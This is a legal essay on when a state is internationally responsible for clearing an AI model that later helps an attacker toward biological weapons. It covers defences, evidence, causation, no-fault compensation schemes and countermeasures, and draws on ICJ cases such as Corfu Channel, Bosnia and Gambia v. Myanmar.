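Suppose that State A opens its files after the attack, and even State B accepts that every official involved honestly believed in March that Model M was safe. That honest belief is not a defence in itself. The ILC Articles recognise six *circumstances precluding wrongfulness*, which work much like defences in a national court, and good faith is not one of them. The six are consent, self-defence, countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps that press a wrongdoing state to comply), force majeure, distress and necessity. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith, but good faith does not in itself excuse a failure to perform them.

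A can also use its honesty to deny that it breached anything. Under the hypothetical care clause, A needs no defence if it tested M honestly and carefully and supervised it properly afterwards, but under the hypothetical availability ban, its officials' beliefs make no difference.

A would much rather deny the breach than plead a defence, partly because a defence would put the burden of proof on A. In its commentary on the Articles, reprinted in the United Nations edition, the International Law Commission explains that the claimant must normally establish responsibility, but that a state relying on one of the six circumstances must justify or excuse its own conduct.

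### An honest evaluator can still be careless

Officials can honestly believe that a model is safe and still have been careless in how they reached that belief. Suppose the head of A's institute hides nothing, wants only a safe model, and sincerely believes that a trial of 40 people has ruled out uplift. If she cleared M on that trial alone, she was still careless, and so was A.

States have long paid for accidents of this kind. In 1906 a French warship was holding rifle practice in a Chinese harbour when a bullet killed an officer on a passing American ship, the *Chattanooga*. The United States accepted that the death was an accident, but it argued that proper precautions by the French officers in charge would have prevented it, and it obtained reparation.

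A state may also be at fault even if its evaluator was careful. In *McCann* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights considered a case in which British soldiers had shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar. The soldiers honestly believed, for what seemed good reasons, that the suspects were about to set off a bomb. The Court did not fault the soldiers for acting on that belief, but it held Britain responsible, by ten votes to nine, because the authorities had planned the operation badly and had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. Likewise, if A gave its best evaluator two days and no access to a version of M without safeguards, her diligence would not excuse A.

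Bad motives do not prove carelessness either. A minister may want M cleared because it will earn money abroad, while the institute runs excellent tests and reports them accurately. B could cite the minister's emails as a reason to examine the test file more closely, but it would still need to find a fault there. The case would be different if the minister had hidden a bad result, because A would then have known of the danger.

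### Two airliners shot down by mistake

Lawyers call a false belief about the facts a *mistake of fact*. In many national systems, a person who makes a reasonable mistake of this kind can escape a criminal conviction. The law is unsettled on whether a state can avoid responsibility in the same way, and much of the argument concerns civilian aircraft. *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft* (Regojo Montero, 2022) describes the treatment of such mistakes as fragmented across four branches of international law.

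On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed the airliner was a hostile military aircraft (*The Downing of Flight PS752*, RMLNLU Law Review, 2021). The United States expressed regret but maintained that it had acted in self-defence, and suggested that it might not be legally responsible if it was mistaken about being under attack. Several other governments, including Britain, France and Germany, seemed to agree. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States settled for $61.8 million, to be paid to the families of the 248 Iranian victims, without admitting legal liability. The Court therefore never decided whether the mistake was an excuse.

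Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, four hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases in Iraq housing American forces. According to Just Security's *Human Shielding (by Omission) in Iran* (2020), a single Iranian officer apparently spotted the plane and could not tell whether it was civilian or military. He spent less than a minute trying to reach his command centre, then fired two missiles. All 176 people aboard died. Iran blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting that its forces had hit the plane by mistake.

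Iran later set aside $150,000 for each victim, or about $26 million in all. Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom did not consider the matter settled, and in 2023 they asked the ICJ to order full reparation.

The officer's mistake may matter under one treaty and not under another. The four states sued in the ICJ under the Montreal Convention of 1971, which requires states to take practicable measures against the intentional destruction of aircraft. Iran can argue that an officer who thought he was firing at a cruise missile did not intend to destroy an airliner. But the four states also complained to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, under Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, which bans the use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight. *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024* (Mutalov, 2026) argues that neither intent nor negligence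 matters under that article.

Recent rulings on Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, give the strict view some support. In May 2025, ICAO's governing council found the case brought by Australia and the Netherlands "well founded in fact and in law" (The Moscow Times, 2025). It was the council's first decision on the merits of a dispute in 80 years, and Russia appealed to the ICJ that September. The European Court of Human Rights also held Russia responsible, although it thought whoever fired the missile had most likely misidentified the target (Firstpost, *In a landmark ruling court finds Russia guilty of shooting down flight*).

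The international lawyer Marko Milanovic suggests that a state need not be in breach when its soldier makes an honest and reasonable mistake about a target in wartime. He tentatively accepts a narrower excuse for a state that wrongly believes it is under attack, limited to reactions on the spot, when there is no time to deliberate. A brief he submitted with Sangeeta Shah in the case about Flight 17 (Milanovic and Shah (2023), in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia, Merits Amicus Curiae Brief*) considers mistakes under both the right to life and the law of armed conflict. The ICJ has been less forgiving about self-defence. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, it said that the requirement that such force be necessary is strict and objective, although it was not ruling on an honest mistake about the facts.

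Even on Milanovic's view, Iran would struggle to defend itself. The BESA Center's *International Law and the Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* points out that the plane would never have been hit if Iran had closed its airspace that day. Just Security's *Iran Plane Downing* (2020) concludes that Iran probably violated the law of armed conflict, even if it is telling the truth about the mistake. Russia is in a similar position over the Azerbaijan Airlines plane that its forces shot down in December 2024. Its officials may say that they closed the airspace and then mistook the plane for a drone, but Mutalov notes that, according to the flight recorder, the plane was damaged several minutes before the closure.

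Leaving M available in September was comparable to leaving an airspace open. Iran could have grounded civilian flights before identifying every aircraft, just as A could have limited M before it finished checking the laboratory's work.

Milanovic's excuse for split-second decisions would not help A anyway. The officer in Tehran had less than a minute to seek guidance, while A's institute could have tested M for more weeks or declined to clear it. In the autumn A took 91 days. Any allowance for A's mistake comes from the duty of care, which already permits reasonable errors.

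Mutalov accepts that an honest and reasonable mistake might, at best, reduce the compensation that a state owes, even though the state remains responsible. The ILC Articles offer little support for this. Compensation under the Articles covers the victim's loss, which is the same however honest the wrongdoer was. The Articles do allow a reduction when the victim's own negligence contributed to its injury, but that depends on B's conduct rather than A's.

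### Was it impossible for A to comply?

Of the listed defences, force majeure comes closest to "we could not have known". Under Article 23, a state must show that an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond its control, made it *materially impossible* to perform the obligation. It cannot rely on force majeure if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

A may argue that M's dangerous ability was the unforeseen event. This argument has some initial appeal because, as Boutin notes, advanced self-learning systems can behave unpredictably. But the Commission also excludes easily foreseeable events, and governments test models because models can behave unexpectedly. The more serious problem is that the defence requires impossibility, and nothing prevented A from refusing the clearance in March or ordering the developer to switch M off in the summer. Both actions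 were possible even though A did not know that it had a reason to take them.

The draft that the Commission provisionally adopted in 1980 would have suited A better, because the defence also covered an event that made it materially impossible for a state "to know that its conduct was not in conformity" with its obligation. The 2001 text omits those words. A court might have applied them to a defect that no existing test could have found, but probably not to one that a larger trial would have revealed.

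The *Rainbow Warrior* tribunal applied the defence strictly. France pleaded force majeure after removing one of its two agents, Major Mafart, from the Pacific island for medical treatment. The tribunal rejected the plea because the test is "absolute and material impossibility", which greater difficulty or expense does not meet. A could not meet that test by showing that a recall would have ruined the developer or caused a political crisis.

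Under the availability ban, A faces a further obstacle because it has arguably assumed the risk that its tests will miss something. It accepted a duty that applies "whether or not the party knows" of the uplift. The Commission requires such an assumption to be unequivocal and directed towards the states to which the obligation is owed, and the quoted words probably meet both requirements.

If the developer published M's weights, A cannot delete the copies abroad. A duty of care never required A to delete them, so A needs no defence there. If a treaty did require A to eliminate every copy, A would have to explain why the impossibility was not its own doing. The Commission allows a plea of impossibility where a state contributed unwittingly, by something it did in good faith that did not make the event any less unforeseen. This might cover A's mistake about how dangerous M was, but not the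 impossibility of retrieving the copies, which anybody could have predicted when A let the developer publish the weights.

A would have a much better case if M had remained a hosted model and a foreign army had seized the data centre that ran it. The Commission mentions the loss of control over territory through an insurrection or another state's military operations. A might also succeed if thieves had stolen the weights despite excellent security, but it would have to show that the theft was hard to foresee, and AI companies already expect people to try to steal weights.

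### Distress and necessity

*Distress* under Article 24 applies when an official has no other reasonable way to save their own life or the life of somebody in their care. The usual case is a pilot who enters foreign airspace to escape a storm. The defence fails if the act is likely to create a comparable or greater danger.

France had more success with distress than with force majeure. The tribunal required an extremely urgent medical or similarly elementary need, a return to compliance once the emergency was over, and a good-faith attempt to get New Zealand's consent. By a majority, it accepted that Mafart's health might have justified his removal, but it held France in breach for failing to send him back when he had recovered. It rejected the plea for the other agent, Captain Prieur. She was pregnant and her father was dying, but neither her life nor the child's was in danger.

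Distress can hardly justify leaving M open to the public. At most, it might excuse an hour of access if, after A restricts M in September, a doctor in a state hospital reconnects to it because nothing else can identify the poison killing her patient.

*Necessity* is broader, because it protects the interests of a whole state or of the international community. Article 25 limits it in several ways:

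- The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril.
- It must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation must not itself exclude the plea.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The leading case on necessity is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. In 1989 Hungary suspended its share of the works on the Danube, and later abandoned them, because it feared for the environment and for Budapest's drinking water. The ICJ accepted that customary law recognises necessity, that protecting the environment can be an essential interest, and that a distant peril can be imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. But it found that the dangers Hungary feared in 1989 were neither sufficiently established nor imminent, and that Hungary had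 other ways of dealing with them and had helped bring about the situation it relied on.

Suppose A says that it left M online in the autumn because its hospitals and power companies were using M to repair their systems during a wave of cyberattacks. Keeping those services running is an essential interest, and the peril may be real. But the plea requires that leaving M online was the only way to protect that interest, and A could have kept M running for the hospitals and power companies while blocking its help with weapons or cutting off the general public. A lawful alternative defeats the plea even if it costs more or is less convenient. B's interest in not being attacked is also at least as essential as A's interest in keeping M unrestricted. A may also have created the problem itself by letting its hospitals depend on a model that it might have to withdraw.

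A state can plead necessity more easily when it acted too abruptly than when it acted too slowly. Suppose A has a treaty with State E under which it must supply M to E's tax office, and A cuts M off for two weeks after the September finding. If nothing less would have stopped M from helping an attacker, A has a plausible plea against E. Britain was in a comparable position in 1967, when the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and spilled oil towards the English coast. After other measures had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. It offered no legal justification, and no state protested.

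### A defence lasts only as long as its cause

Under Article 27, a state must resume compliance when, and to the extent that, the circumstance excusing its non-compliance ends. Suppose insurgents hold the data centre from 5 September to 20 October. Force majeure could then excuse A's failure to restrict M for those 45 days. It would not excuse the six weeks from 20 October to 1 December, which include the November attack. If A could still have switched off M in a different data centre during the occupation, it should have done so.

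Even if the defence succeeds, A may still have to pay for the loss its conduct caused. The Commission reasons that a state should not be able to protect its own interests at an innocent state's expense. Hungary accepted that necessity would not free it from compensating its partner.

Tribunals have disagreed about whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still pay compensation. After Argentina's economic crisis, two American investors brought separate claims over the government's emergency measures. In *CMS* (2005), the tribunal rejected the plea of necessity but thought that compensation would have been due even if the plea had succeeded. In *LG&E*, a year later, another tribunal accepted that an emergency excused Argentina and left the investor to bear the losses from that period. It relied mainly on the wording of an investment treaty. If A established necessity against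 B, B would have a strong argument for payment, since it had neither chosen the risk nor profited from M.

### When A trusted somebody else

A may have acted honestly and carefully but been deceived by the developer. Suppose the developer ran 25 tests, deleted the three worst results and gave A the other 22. Under a duty of care, A has a good defence if it checked the data reasonably and found nothing odd, but a weak one if the agreed protocol listed 25 tests and nobody asked about the missing three. Under the availability ban, the deception does not affect B's claim, because A guaranteed the outcome to B. A can sue or prosecute the developer under its own law and perhaps recover some of what it pays B.

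A state cannot use this excuse if the deceiver was part of the state. If A's army had discovered M's uplift in July and kept the result secret from the institute, a court would probably treat the army's knowledge as A's own. Otherwise a government could protect itself by preventing its soldiers from sharing what they knew with its testers.

If another government or an international body cleared M, alone or together with A, that clearance is useful evidence of care, especially if the other testers were more experienced and worked independently. But A still has its own obligations. In the *Bosphorus* case of 2005, Ireland had impounded a leased aircraft because European Community law required it to. The European Court of Human Rights presumed that Ireland had respected human rights, since the Community protected them to an equivalent standard, but a claimant could rebut the presumption by showing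 that the protection had been manifestly deficient in the particular case. The same approach would work for M. A could rely on an international clearance unless it had reason to know that the body had tested an older version of M or had not tested it on biology.

### What if B had approved M too?

Consent is one of the six defences, so A will look for evidence that B agreed. Under Article 20, consent must be valid, which depends partly on whether the person who gave it had authority, and it excuses only conduct that stays within its limits. If B's health ministry bought M for its hospitals in April, B agreed only to the use of M in hospitals. The Commission gives the example of a state that lets foreign airliners cross its territory, which does not mean it has agreed to flights carrying troops. B's consent also would not affect A's obligations to anyone else.

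Approval after the event may amount to a *waiver*, by which B gives up its claim, or to *acquiescence*, by which B's conduct shows that it has let the claim lapse. A short silence is rarely enough. Nauru became independent in 1968 and did not sue Australia over the phosphate mining until 1989, but the ICJ still let the case go ahead.

*Estoppel* could be more useful to A. It stops a state from reversing a clear position if another state has relied on it and would be harmed by the reversal. Suppose B's institute tested M alongside A's in March and wrote that it was satisfied with the methods and had no objection to the release. A then cleared M. A court might well refuse to let B argue later that those methods were careless.

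B will answer that it was mistaken too. Thailand tried a similar argument in *Temple of Preah Vihear* (ICJ, 1962). It had received a French map in 1908 that put the temple in Cambodia, but it did not object for decades. When it later argued that the map was wrong, the Court held that a state cannot plead an error it helped to cause, could have avoided, or had reason to suspect. B's institute could have noticed that a sample was too small as easily as A's could.

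But B approved the tests on the evidence available in March. Its approval does not cover results that A withheld or A's response to a warning in September. B could therefore lose its complaint about the clearance and still keep the one about the 91 days.

### A clause to protect careful states

States could write a good-faith defence into a treaty, because a more specific agreement takes precedence over the general rules on defences. The following clause, like the earlier ones, is hypothetical.

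**(d) The protection clause.** A party is not responsible for weapons uplift that its assessment of a model failed to detect if the party shows that:

1. before the release, it assessed the model under the agreed testing standard then in force;
2. within 14 days of the clearance, it disclosed the results to the other parties in confidence, including those that were unfavourable or inconclusive;
3. it neither knew nor had good reason to suspect that the assessment was wrong or incomplete;
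4. within 72 hours of receiving credible evidence of serious uplift, it limited access to the model and warned the other parties.

A party that fails to meet the fourth condition loses this protection from the end of the 72 hours.

This defence would mostly give A certainty about what counts as careful if combined with the care clause, but it would change the result if combined with the availability ban. If A met the first three conditions and received the laboratory's finding on 1 September, its protection would last from the April release until 4 September. A would have no protection in November, because it had still not limited M or warned anybody.

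The obvious objection is that governments would do what the standard requires and no more. If the standard accepted a trial of 40 people, the clause would protect many clearances that a larger trial would have prevented. Developers could train their models to do well on the listed tests. Governments with large AI industries would also have a reason to keep the standard weak, since it would protect them as well as a strong one.

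The third condition answers part of the objection. An institute that knows its trial was too small has good reason to suspect that the assessment is incomplete, even if the standard allowed a trial of that size. Similarly, European product liability law has since 1985 generally let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, which is harder than proving that the product passed the required tests. Disclosure should help too, because the other parties' experts can object to a poor trial while the model is new. The treaty could also make each version of the standard expire after six months, so that a government that blocked improvements would lose its own protection along with everyone else's.

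Some box-ticking would remain under this clause, because officials with a checklist tend to follow it, and a lazy institute could argue about what counts as "good reason to suspect". But a government that is held responsible for every honest error has a reason to avoid further tests and keep bad news to itself. Under this clause, it would lose its protection if it did either. I think this incentive is worth some box-ticking, provided that the standard is demanding.

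The clause is harder to defend to B, the victim. If the attacker got everything he needed from M in May, the clause would protect A and leave B with the whole loss, although B had no part in releasing M. The parties could deal with this by separating blame from payment, as Article 27 already allows for the listed defences. A would not count as a wrongdoer but would still pay an agreed share of B's material loss.

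## How would a breach be proved, and what would the state owe?

State B may have a good case against State A and still get nothing. It needs a body with the power to hear its complaint, and most of the proof is in A's files or on the developer's computers.

### Who may complain

An *injured state* has the fullest rights. Under Article 42 of the ILC Articles, B is an injured state if A owed the obligation to B individually, as it would under the Corfu Channel duty. If A owed the obligation to a group of states, as under the BWC, the breach must "specially affect" B, and an attack on B's territory would surely meet that test.

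Before the attack, B has a weaker claim to be an injured state. Under the hypothetical deadline clause, A is in breach from 2 October, but during that month M is no more dangerous to B than to any other state. Article 42 also treats every party as injured when a breach radically changes the position of them all. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, because each party gives up its weapons on the understanding that the others will too. If A secretly built biological weapons, every party to the BWC could call itself injured, but one bad clearance hardly changes every party's position so radically.

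Article 48 fills much of this gap. It lets any party to a treaty complain about a breach of an obligation that protects the parties' common interest. The leading example is The Gambia's case against Myanmar over the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had not been harmed, while Bangladesh had taken in the refugees. The ICJ held in *Application of the Genocide Convention* (2022) that any party to the Convention could sue, whatever the victims' nationality, and that Bangladesh's burden did not change this.

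On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. It ordered a programme of restitution and compensation, with a report due in two years, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026) points out that the Court had never before ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. In 2001 the International Law Commission had described the part of Article 48 that allows such requests as a development of the law.

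So a distant State F could complain about M in October, before anyone was hurt. After the attack, it could also claim reparation for B's citizens if B was too dependent on A to sue it. No court has decided whether Article IV of the BWC protects a common interest in this sense, but it is a strong candidate because the BWC is a treaty against germ weapons.

### Where the complaint could go

A state with the right to complain of a breach still needs a court with jurisdiction. In 1995 the ICJ accepted that all states have an interest in self-determination, but it declined to rule on Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue because Article IX of the Genocide Convention gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes under that treaty. The BWC has no such article, and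 the CWC allows disputes to go to the ICJ only by mutual consent, which A can refuse.

Some states have made declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes in general, usually with exceptions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one in force.

Under the BWC, B can request consultations (Article V) or complain to the Security Council (Article VI). Russia made the first Article VI complaint in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine. Its proposal for an investigation needed nine votes and received two, with three against and ten abstentions. The three opponents were permanent members, so they could have vetoed the proposal even if it had received nine votes. If A is a permanent member or a close ally of one, B can expect little from a complaint to the Council. The Council has rarely enforced the UN Charter's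 requirement that a party to a dispute abstain from some votes.

The CWC gives B more options. B can ask A for an explanation, which A must give within ten days. B can also demand a *challenge inspection* of a site in A, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. No state appears ever to have requested one. Inspectors who know how to take samples from a chemical reactor would also need quite different skills to examine M.

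A less obvious route is the Terrorist Bombings Convention of 1997, which covers attacks in public places with devices that release toxic chemicals or biological agents. Its parties must take all practicable measures to prevent preparations on their territory for such attacks, and a party can take a dispute to the ICJ if the two sides fail to organise an arbitration within six months. A may have opted out of that clause when it joined. Even if it did not, B would still have to show that an attacker who questioned a model hosted in A from abroad was making preparations on A's territory.

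These gaps matter to anyone drafting a weapons-assistance prohibition. Without a clause giving a court jurisdiction, even the strict availability ban would leave B with little more than a right to protest.

### Who holds the evidence

B needs evidence from several places:

| Evidence | What it could show | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Test protocol, raw results, internal warnings | Whether A was careful in March | A's institute, partly the developer |
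| Emails and meeting notes from September | When A knew, and what it considered doing | A's ministries |
| Usage logs | When the attacker used M, and for what | The developer |
| The attacker's computer and notes | What he learned from M and what he knew already | Whoever arrested him, perhaps B |
| A copy of M as it was in March | Whether the uplift existed then | The developer |

The attacker's computer may be B's best starting point, since B might have it without needing anyone's permission. If the attacker saved his conversations with M, B can use them to date the help he received without waiting for the logs.

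B bears the burden of proof, but the ICJ relaxes it a little for official records. In 2010 it decided the case of Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) had arrested and expelled. The Court reasoned that a public authority that followed the proper procedure can usually produce documents to show it. If A says that its institute repeated the developer's tests but has no record of doing so, a court may well doubt the claim.

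If A refuses to hand over its files, the Court can take formal note of the refusal but cannot force A to produce them. It has also hesitated to hold secrecy against a state. Britain withheld naval orders in the Corfu Channel case, and the Court drew no conclusion about their contents. When Serbia blacked out parts of its defence council's minutes, Bosnia asked the Court to order Serbia to produce the full text, but the Court did not do so.

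A has a better reason for secrecy than most governments, since its test file may explain how M helps people make weapons. A tribunal could let independent experts read the file and report only on whether the testing was sound. The ICJ can appoint such experts, as it did in the Corfu Channel case. If somebody has kept the March version of M, the experts could also repeat the laboratory's tests on it, because it will behave much as it did in March. Tribunals can rarely recreate the events they are judging in this way.

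The Myanmar judgment may help B to use other people's investigations. In the Bosnia case the judges could rely on a criminal tribunal's findings, but Opinio Juris' *From Fact-Finding to Fact-Proving at the ICJ* (2026) noted that they had no such findings for Myanmar. The Court relied mainly on UN investigators, and Marko Milanovic, in EJIL: Talk!, considers its approach to fact-finding more flexible than in the past. In B's case, the outside laboratory would serve the same purpose as those investigators. But the six dissenting judges thought the majority had been too flexible with the evidence, so different judges might return to the older practice. Much of the disagreement, however, was about inferring an intent to destroy a people, which B does not have to prove.

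Evidence can also disappear. In January 2020 the Court ordered Myanmar to preserve evidence. Myanmar also had to report regularly on its compliance (Becker, *Merits Hearings End in ICJ Genocide Case Between The Gambia and Myanmar*, 2026). The Gambia's lawyers still accused it of destroying evidence (The Standard, *Gambia accuses Myanmar of hiding genocide evidence*, 2026). B should ask for a similar order covering the logs and every version of M, but even that could come too late. If the developer deletes ordinary conversations after 30 days, the attacker's questions from May were gone before the laboratory published anything.

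### What A owes if nobody was attacked

If B's police arrest the attacker in October, A may still have broken the availability ban or the deadline clause, because neither requires an attack. If it has, it must end any continuing breach, as it would after an attack, and B may ask for *satisfaction*, a remedy for injuries that cannot be valued in money. Satisfaction can be an apology, an acknowledgement of the breach or a court's declaration that the breach occurred.

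B or State F might also want guarantees that A will not repeat the breach. In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), the ICJ weighed the nature of the obligation, the gravity of the wrong and the risk of repetition. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court did not start from its usual presumption that a state will behave well in future, and Myanmar's persistent denial of any harm counted against it. The Court still refused to order citizenship for all Rohingya. By this test, a court would be unlikely to order guarantees from A if A had admitted the mistake and replaced its protocol, and more likely to do so if A kept insisting that M was harmless.

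B might recover some money even without an attack. In 2018 the ICJ awarded Costa Rica part of what it had spent on flights and satellite images to monitor Nicaragua's unlawful works on its territory. B might likewise claim the cost of extra hospital supplies it bought because of M. It would have to show that it bought them because A broke the rule and would not have needed them anyway.

### Why Bosnia received no compensation

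After an attack, A must make full reparation for the injury its breach caused. A cannot restore the dead, so B will mostly want compensation, which requires a causal link between the breach and the loss.

In 2007 the ICJ held that Serbia would owe compensation for failing to prevent the Srebrenica genocide only if there was a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between that failure and the harm. The court had to be able to conclude, with a sufficient degree of certainty, that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia complied. Nobody had shown that, so the court gave Bosnia a declaration of Serbia's breach as satisfaction and awarded no money.

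This rule is awkward for duties of prevention, because a state breaches such a duty by not trying, and the best evidence of whether trying would have worked then never exists. A's position is a little weaker than Serbia's, because the effect of switching off a hosted model is easier to predict than the effect of asking an army to stop. If the logs show that M gave the attacker a missing step on 20 October, B can argue that a restriction in September would have denied him that step.

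The Court was more generous in 2022, when it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million for its part in the war in the DRC, as the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ's Armed Activities Reparations Judgment* reports. According to the Panafrican News Agency, this was made up of $225 million for damage to people, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources, to be paid in five yearly instalments. The DRC had asked for more than $11 billion.

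In *Armed Activities* (2022), the ICJ kept the test of a sufficiently direct and certain link between breach and injury, but added that the link required may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. In Ituri, a district Uganda had occupied, Uganda had to prove that a particular injury was not due to its failures as occupier. Outside Ituri, it owed nothing for the acts of rebels it did not control, unless its own unlawful support had contributed to the damage.

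B will ask the tribunal to apply the Ituri rule, and A will argue that its position is closer to Uganda's outside Ituri. A has the stronger argument about the attacker, since it never controlled him or the place where he worked. But it did have legal authority over the developer, and it may be the only party able to find out what M told him. A tribunal could reasonably require A to explain the logs without requiring it to disprove the whole causal link.

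The 2022 judgment also shows that a claim can succeed even when the size of the loss is uncertain. The DRC claimed 180,000 civilian deaths. The Court thought the evidence pointed to between 10,000 and 15,000, and awarded a single overall sum for damage to people without setting an amount for each death. This approach would help B if an epidemic left incomplete records, but it would help less in proving that the epidemic would not have happened without A's breach.

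### Two per cent and six per cent

Suppose experts agree that an attacker of this kind had a 2 per cent chance of success without M and a 6 per cent chance with it. B lost $900 million.

1. Of 100 such attackers without M, 2 would succeed. Of 100 with M, 6 would.
2. M therefore accounts for 6 − 2 = 4 of the 6 successes.
3. As a share, that is 4 ÷ 6 ≈ 67 per cent. Two thirds of $900 million is $600 million.

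Two thirds is the minimum on these figures, because the calculation assumes that M never spoils an attack that would otherwise have worked. If bad advice from M caused one of the two who would have succeeded anyway to fail, only one of the six successes would have happened without M, and M's share would be five sixths.

A tribunal might still award an amount very different from $600 million, partly because courts often treat causation as a yes-or-no question. If B must show only that M was more likely than not to have made the difference, 67 per cent is enough and A owes the full $900 million. But 67 per cent is probably too little if the tribunal requires the certainty required of Bosnia, and A would then owe nothing.

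A good argument for the proportional award is that A's total payments would match the losses M made possible. If all six successful attacks came to court and each cost $900 million, A would pay $600 million per attack, or $3.6 billion in total, which equals the loss from the four attacks that M made possible. Under the more-likely-than-not test, A would pay for all six attacks, and under the stricter test it would pay for none. The House of Lords adopted a proportional approach in 2006 for workers whom several employers had exposed to asbestos, but Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma within months because it left some victims without full compensation. The ICJ has not openly adopted such a rule.

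For some of B's claims, the figures also rest on the wrong comparison, between a world with M and a world without it. A owes compensation for the difference its *breach* made. If A's clearance was careful and its only breach was the delay in the autumn, the right comparison is with an attacker who lost access to M in September. By then he might already have learned most of what he needed, which would leave him a 5 per cent chance. A's share would then fall from two thirds of the loss to (6 − 5) ÷ 6, or one sixth, which is $150 million. A would owe the same sum if it should never have cleared M but a rival model would have given the attacker a 5 per cent chance.

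The experts would probably disagree too, because their percentages would come from trials with volunteers, who may be nothing like this attacker. If he was a trained scientist and M raised his chance of success from 30 to 32 per cent, M's share of that chance is only 2 ÷ 32, about 6 per cent. Even for volunteers, the uncertainty can be wide. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate was that models make success 1.42 times as likely. That puts the models' share at 30 per cent (1 − 1 ÷ 1.42), but the share ranges from zero to 62 per cent across the confidence interval.

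State A may also argue that the attacker's choice to attack broke the chain of causation. That argument is weak when the state's duty was to prevent such choices. Albania had to pay Britain £843,947 for the damage in the Corfu Channel, although someone else had apparently laid the mines.

### Paying without a breach

Under the International Law Commission's Articles, responsibility arises only from a wrongful act, but states can agree to pay for harm whether or not anybody did wrong. The clearest example is the Space Liability Convention of 1972, which makes a state that launches an object into space absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. For damage in space, however, the victim must prove fault.

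In January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada spent almost C$14 million on the search and clean-up and claimed about C$6 million of it. It did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had been careless. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half the claim, without admitting liability. It had little reason to pay apart from Canada's legal claim.

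In 2006 the International Law Commission proposed broader principles on the allocation of loss from hazardous activities, under which states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims across borders. The operator would normally be liable without proof of fault and would carry insurance, and industry funds or public money would cover any shortfall. The principles do not bind states, and the Commission wrote them for the same physical hazards as its Prevention Articles, so for M they could serve only as a template for a new treaty.

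Such a scheme would appeal to B mainly because B would no longer need A's test files, since how careful A was would not matter. Unlike the availability ban, it would also give A a reason to keep testing after release. If A pays only for actual damage, finding the danger early and restricting M can save it money.

But liability without fault still requires causation. Canada could match pieces of the satellite to the launch. B would have to show what M contributed to an attack that a person planned and carried out, which would reopen the argument over two and six per cent. A treaty could shorten that argument with a presumption, for example that A pays half the loss once B shows that the attacker used M for important technical work, unless A proves that M made no difference. Half is an arbitrary share, but requiring A to pay either the whole loss or nothing would be at least as arbitrary.

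The scale of the harm is a harder problem, because an engineered epidemic could cost more than A's annual budget and no insurer would cover it. The United States and the Soviet Union, which launched most satellites, could accept unlimited liability for damage from them partly because falling debris rarely hurts anyone. For AI, states would probably insist on a cap, as they have for nuclear accidents, and the victims would bear any losses above it.

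A capped fund, paid for by a levy on developers, therefore looks more suitable than a copy of the space treaty. It could pay B within months, while A's conduct was still in dispute, and it would still work if the attacker had combined three models from three countries. But it should not replace responsibility for breach, because the levy would cost A's government nothing, and without a separate duty of care A would have less reason to test M properly.

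### What B may do by itself

Winning a case does not guarantee payment. Albania left the Corfu Channel award unpaid for more than four decades and agreed in 1992 to pay $2 million. Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, expects similar difficulty in turning the Myanmar judgment into redress.

B can always take unfriendly steps that break no rule, such as recalling its ambassador or, if its trade agreements allow, banning M at home. Countermeasures are steps that would otherwise be unlawful. For example, B might suspend a treaty that lets A's companies bid for B's public contracts until A restricts M or pays what it owes.

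B must first call on A to comply, tell A what it plans to do and offer to negotiate, although the United Nations text of Article 52 lets B take urgent steps to preserve its rights. The measure must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. B may not use force or violate fundamental human rights. It must suspend the measure if A has ended the breach and the dispute is before a court that can bind them both.

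B's response must be proportionate, but it need not match the breach exactly. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal ruled on a dispute that began when France stopped the airline Pan Am from moving passengers to a smaller aircraft in London. The United States responded by moving to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles. The tribunal did not find this clearly disproportionate, even though it was probably more severe than France's action.

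B could not lawfully retaliate by clearing dangerous models of its own. A countermeasure may suspend only duties that B owes to A, and B owes its duties under the BWC to every other party as well. Breaking into A's data centre to delete M would not qualify as a countermeasure either, because B could not undo the deletion. Temporarily disrupting the servers would be easier to defend, and some governments accept cyber operations as countermeasures in principle. But if the outage hit hospitals in State E, B would be responsible to E for that harm.

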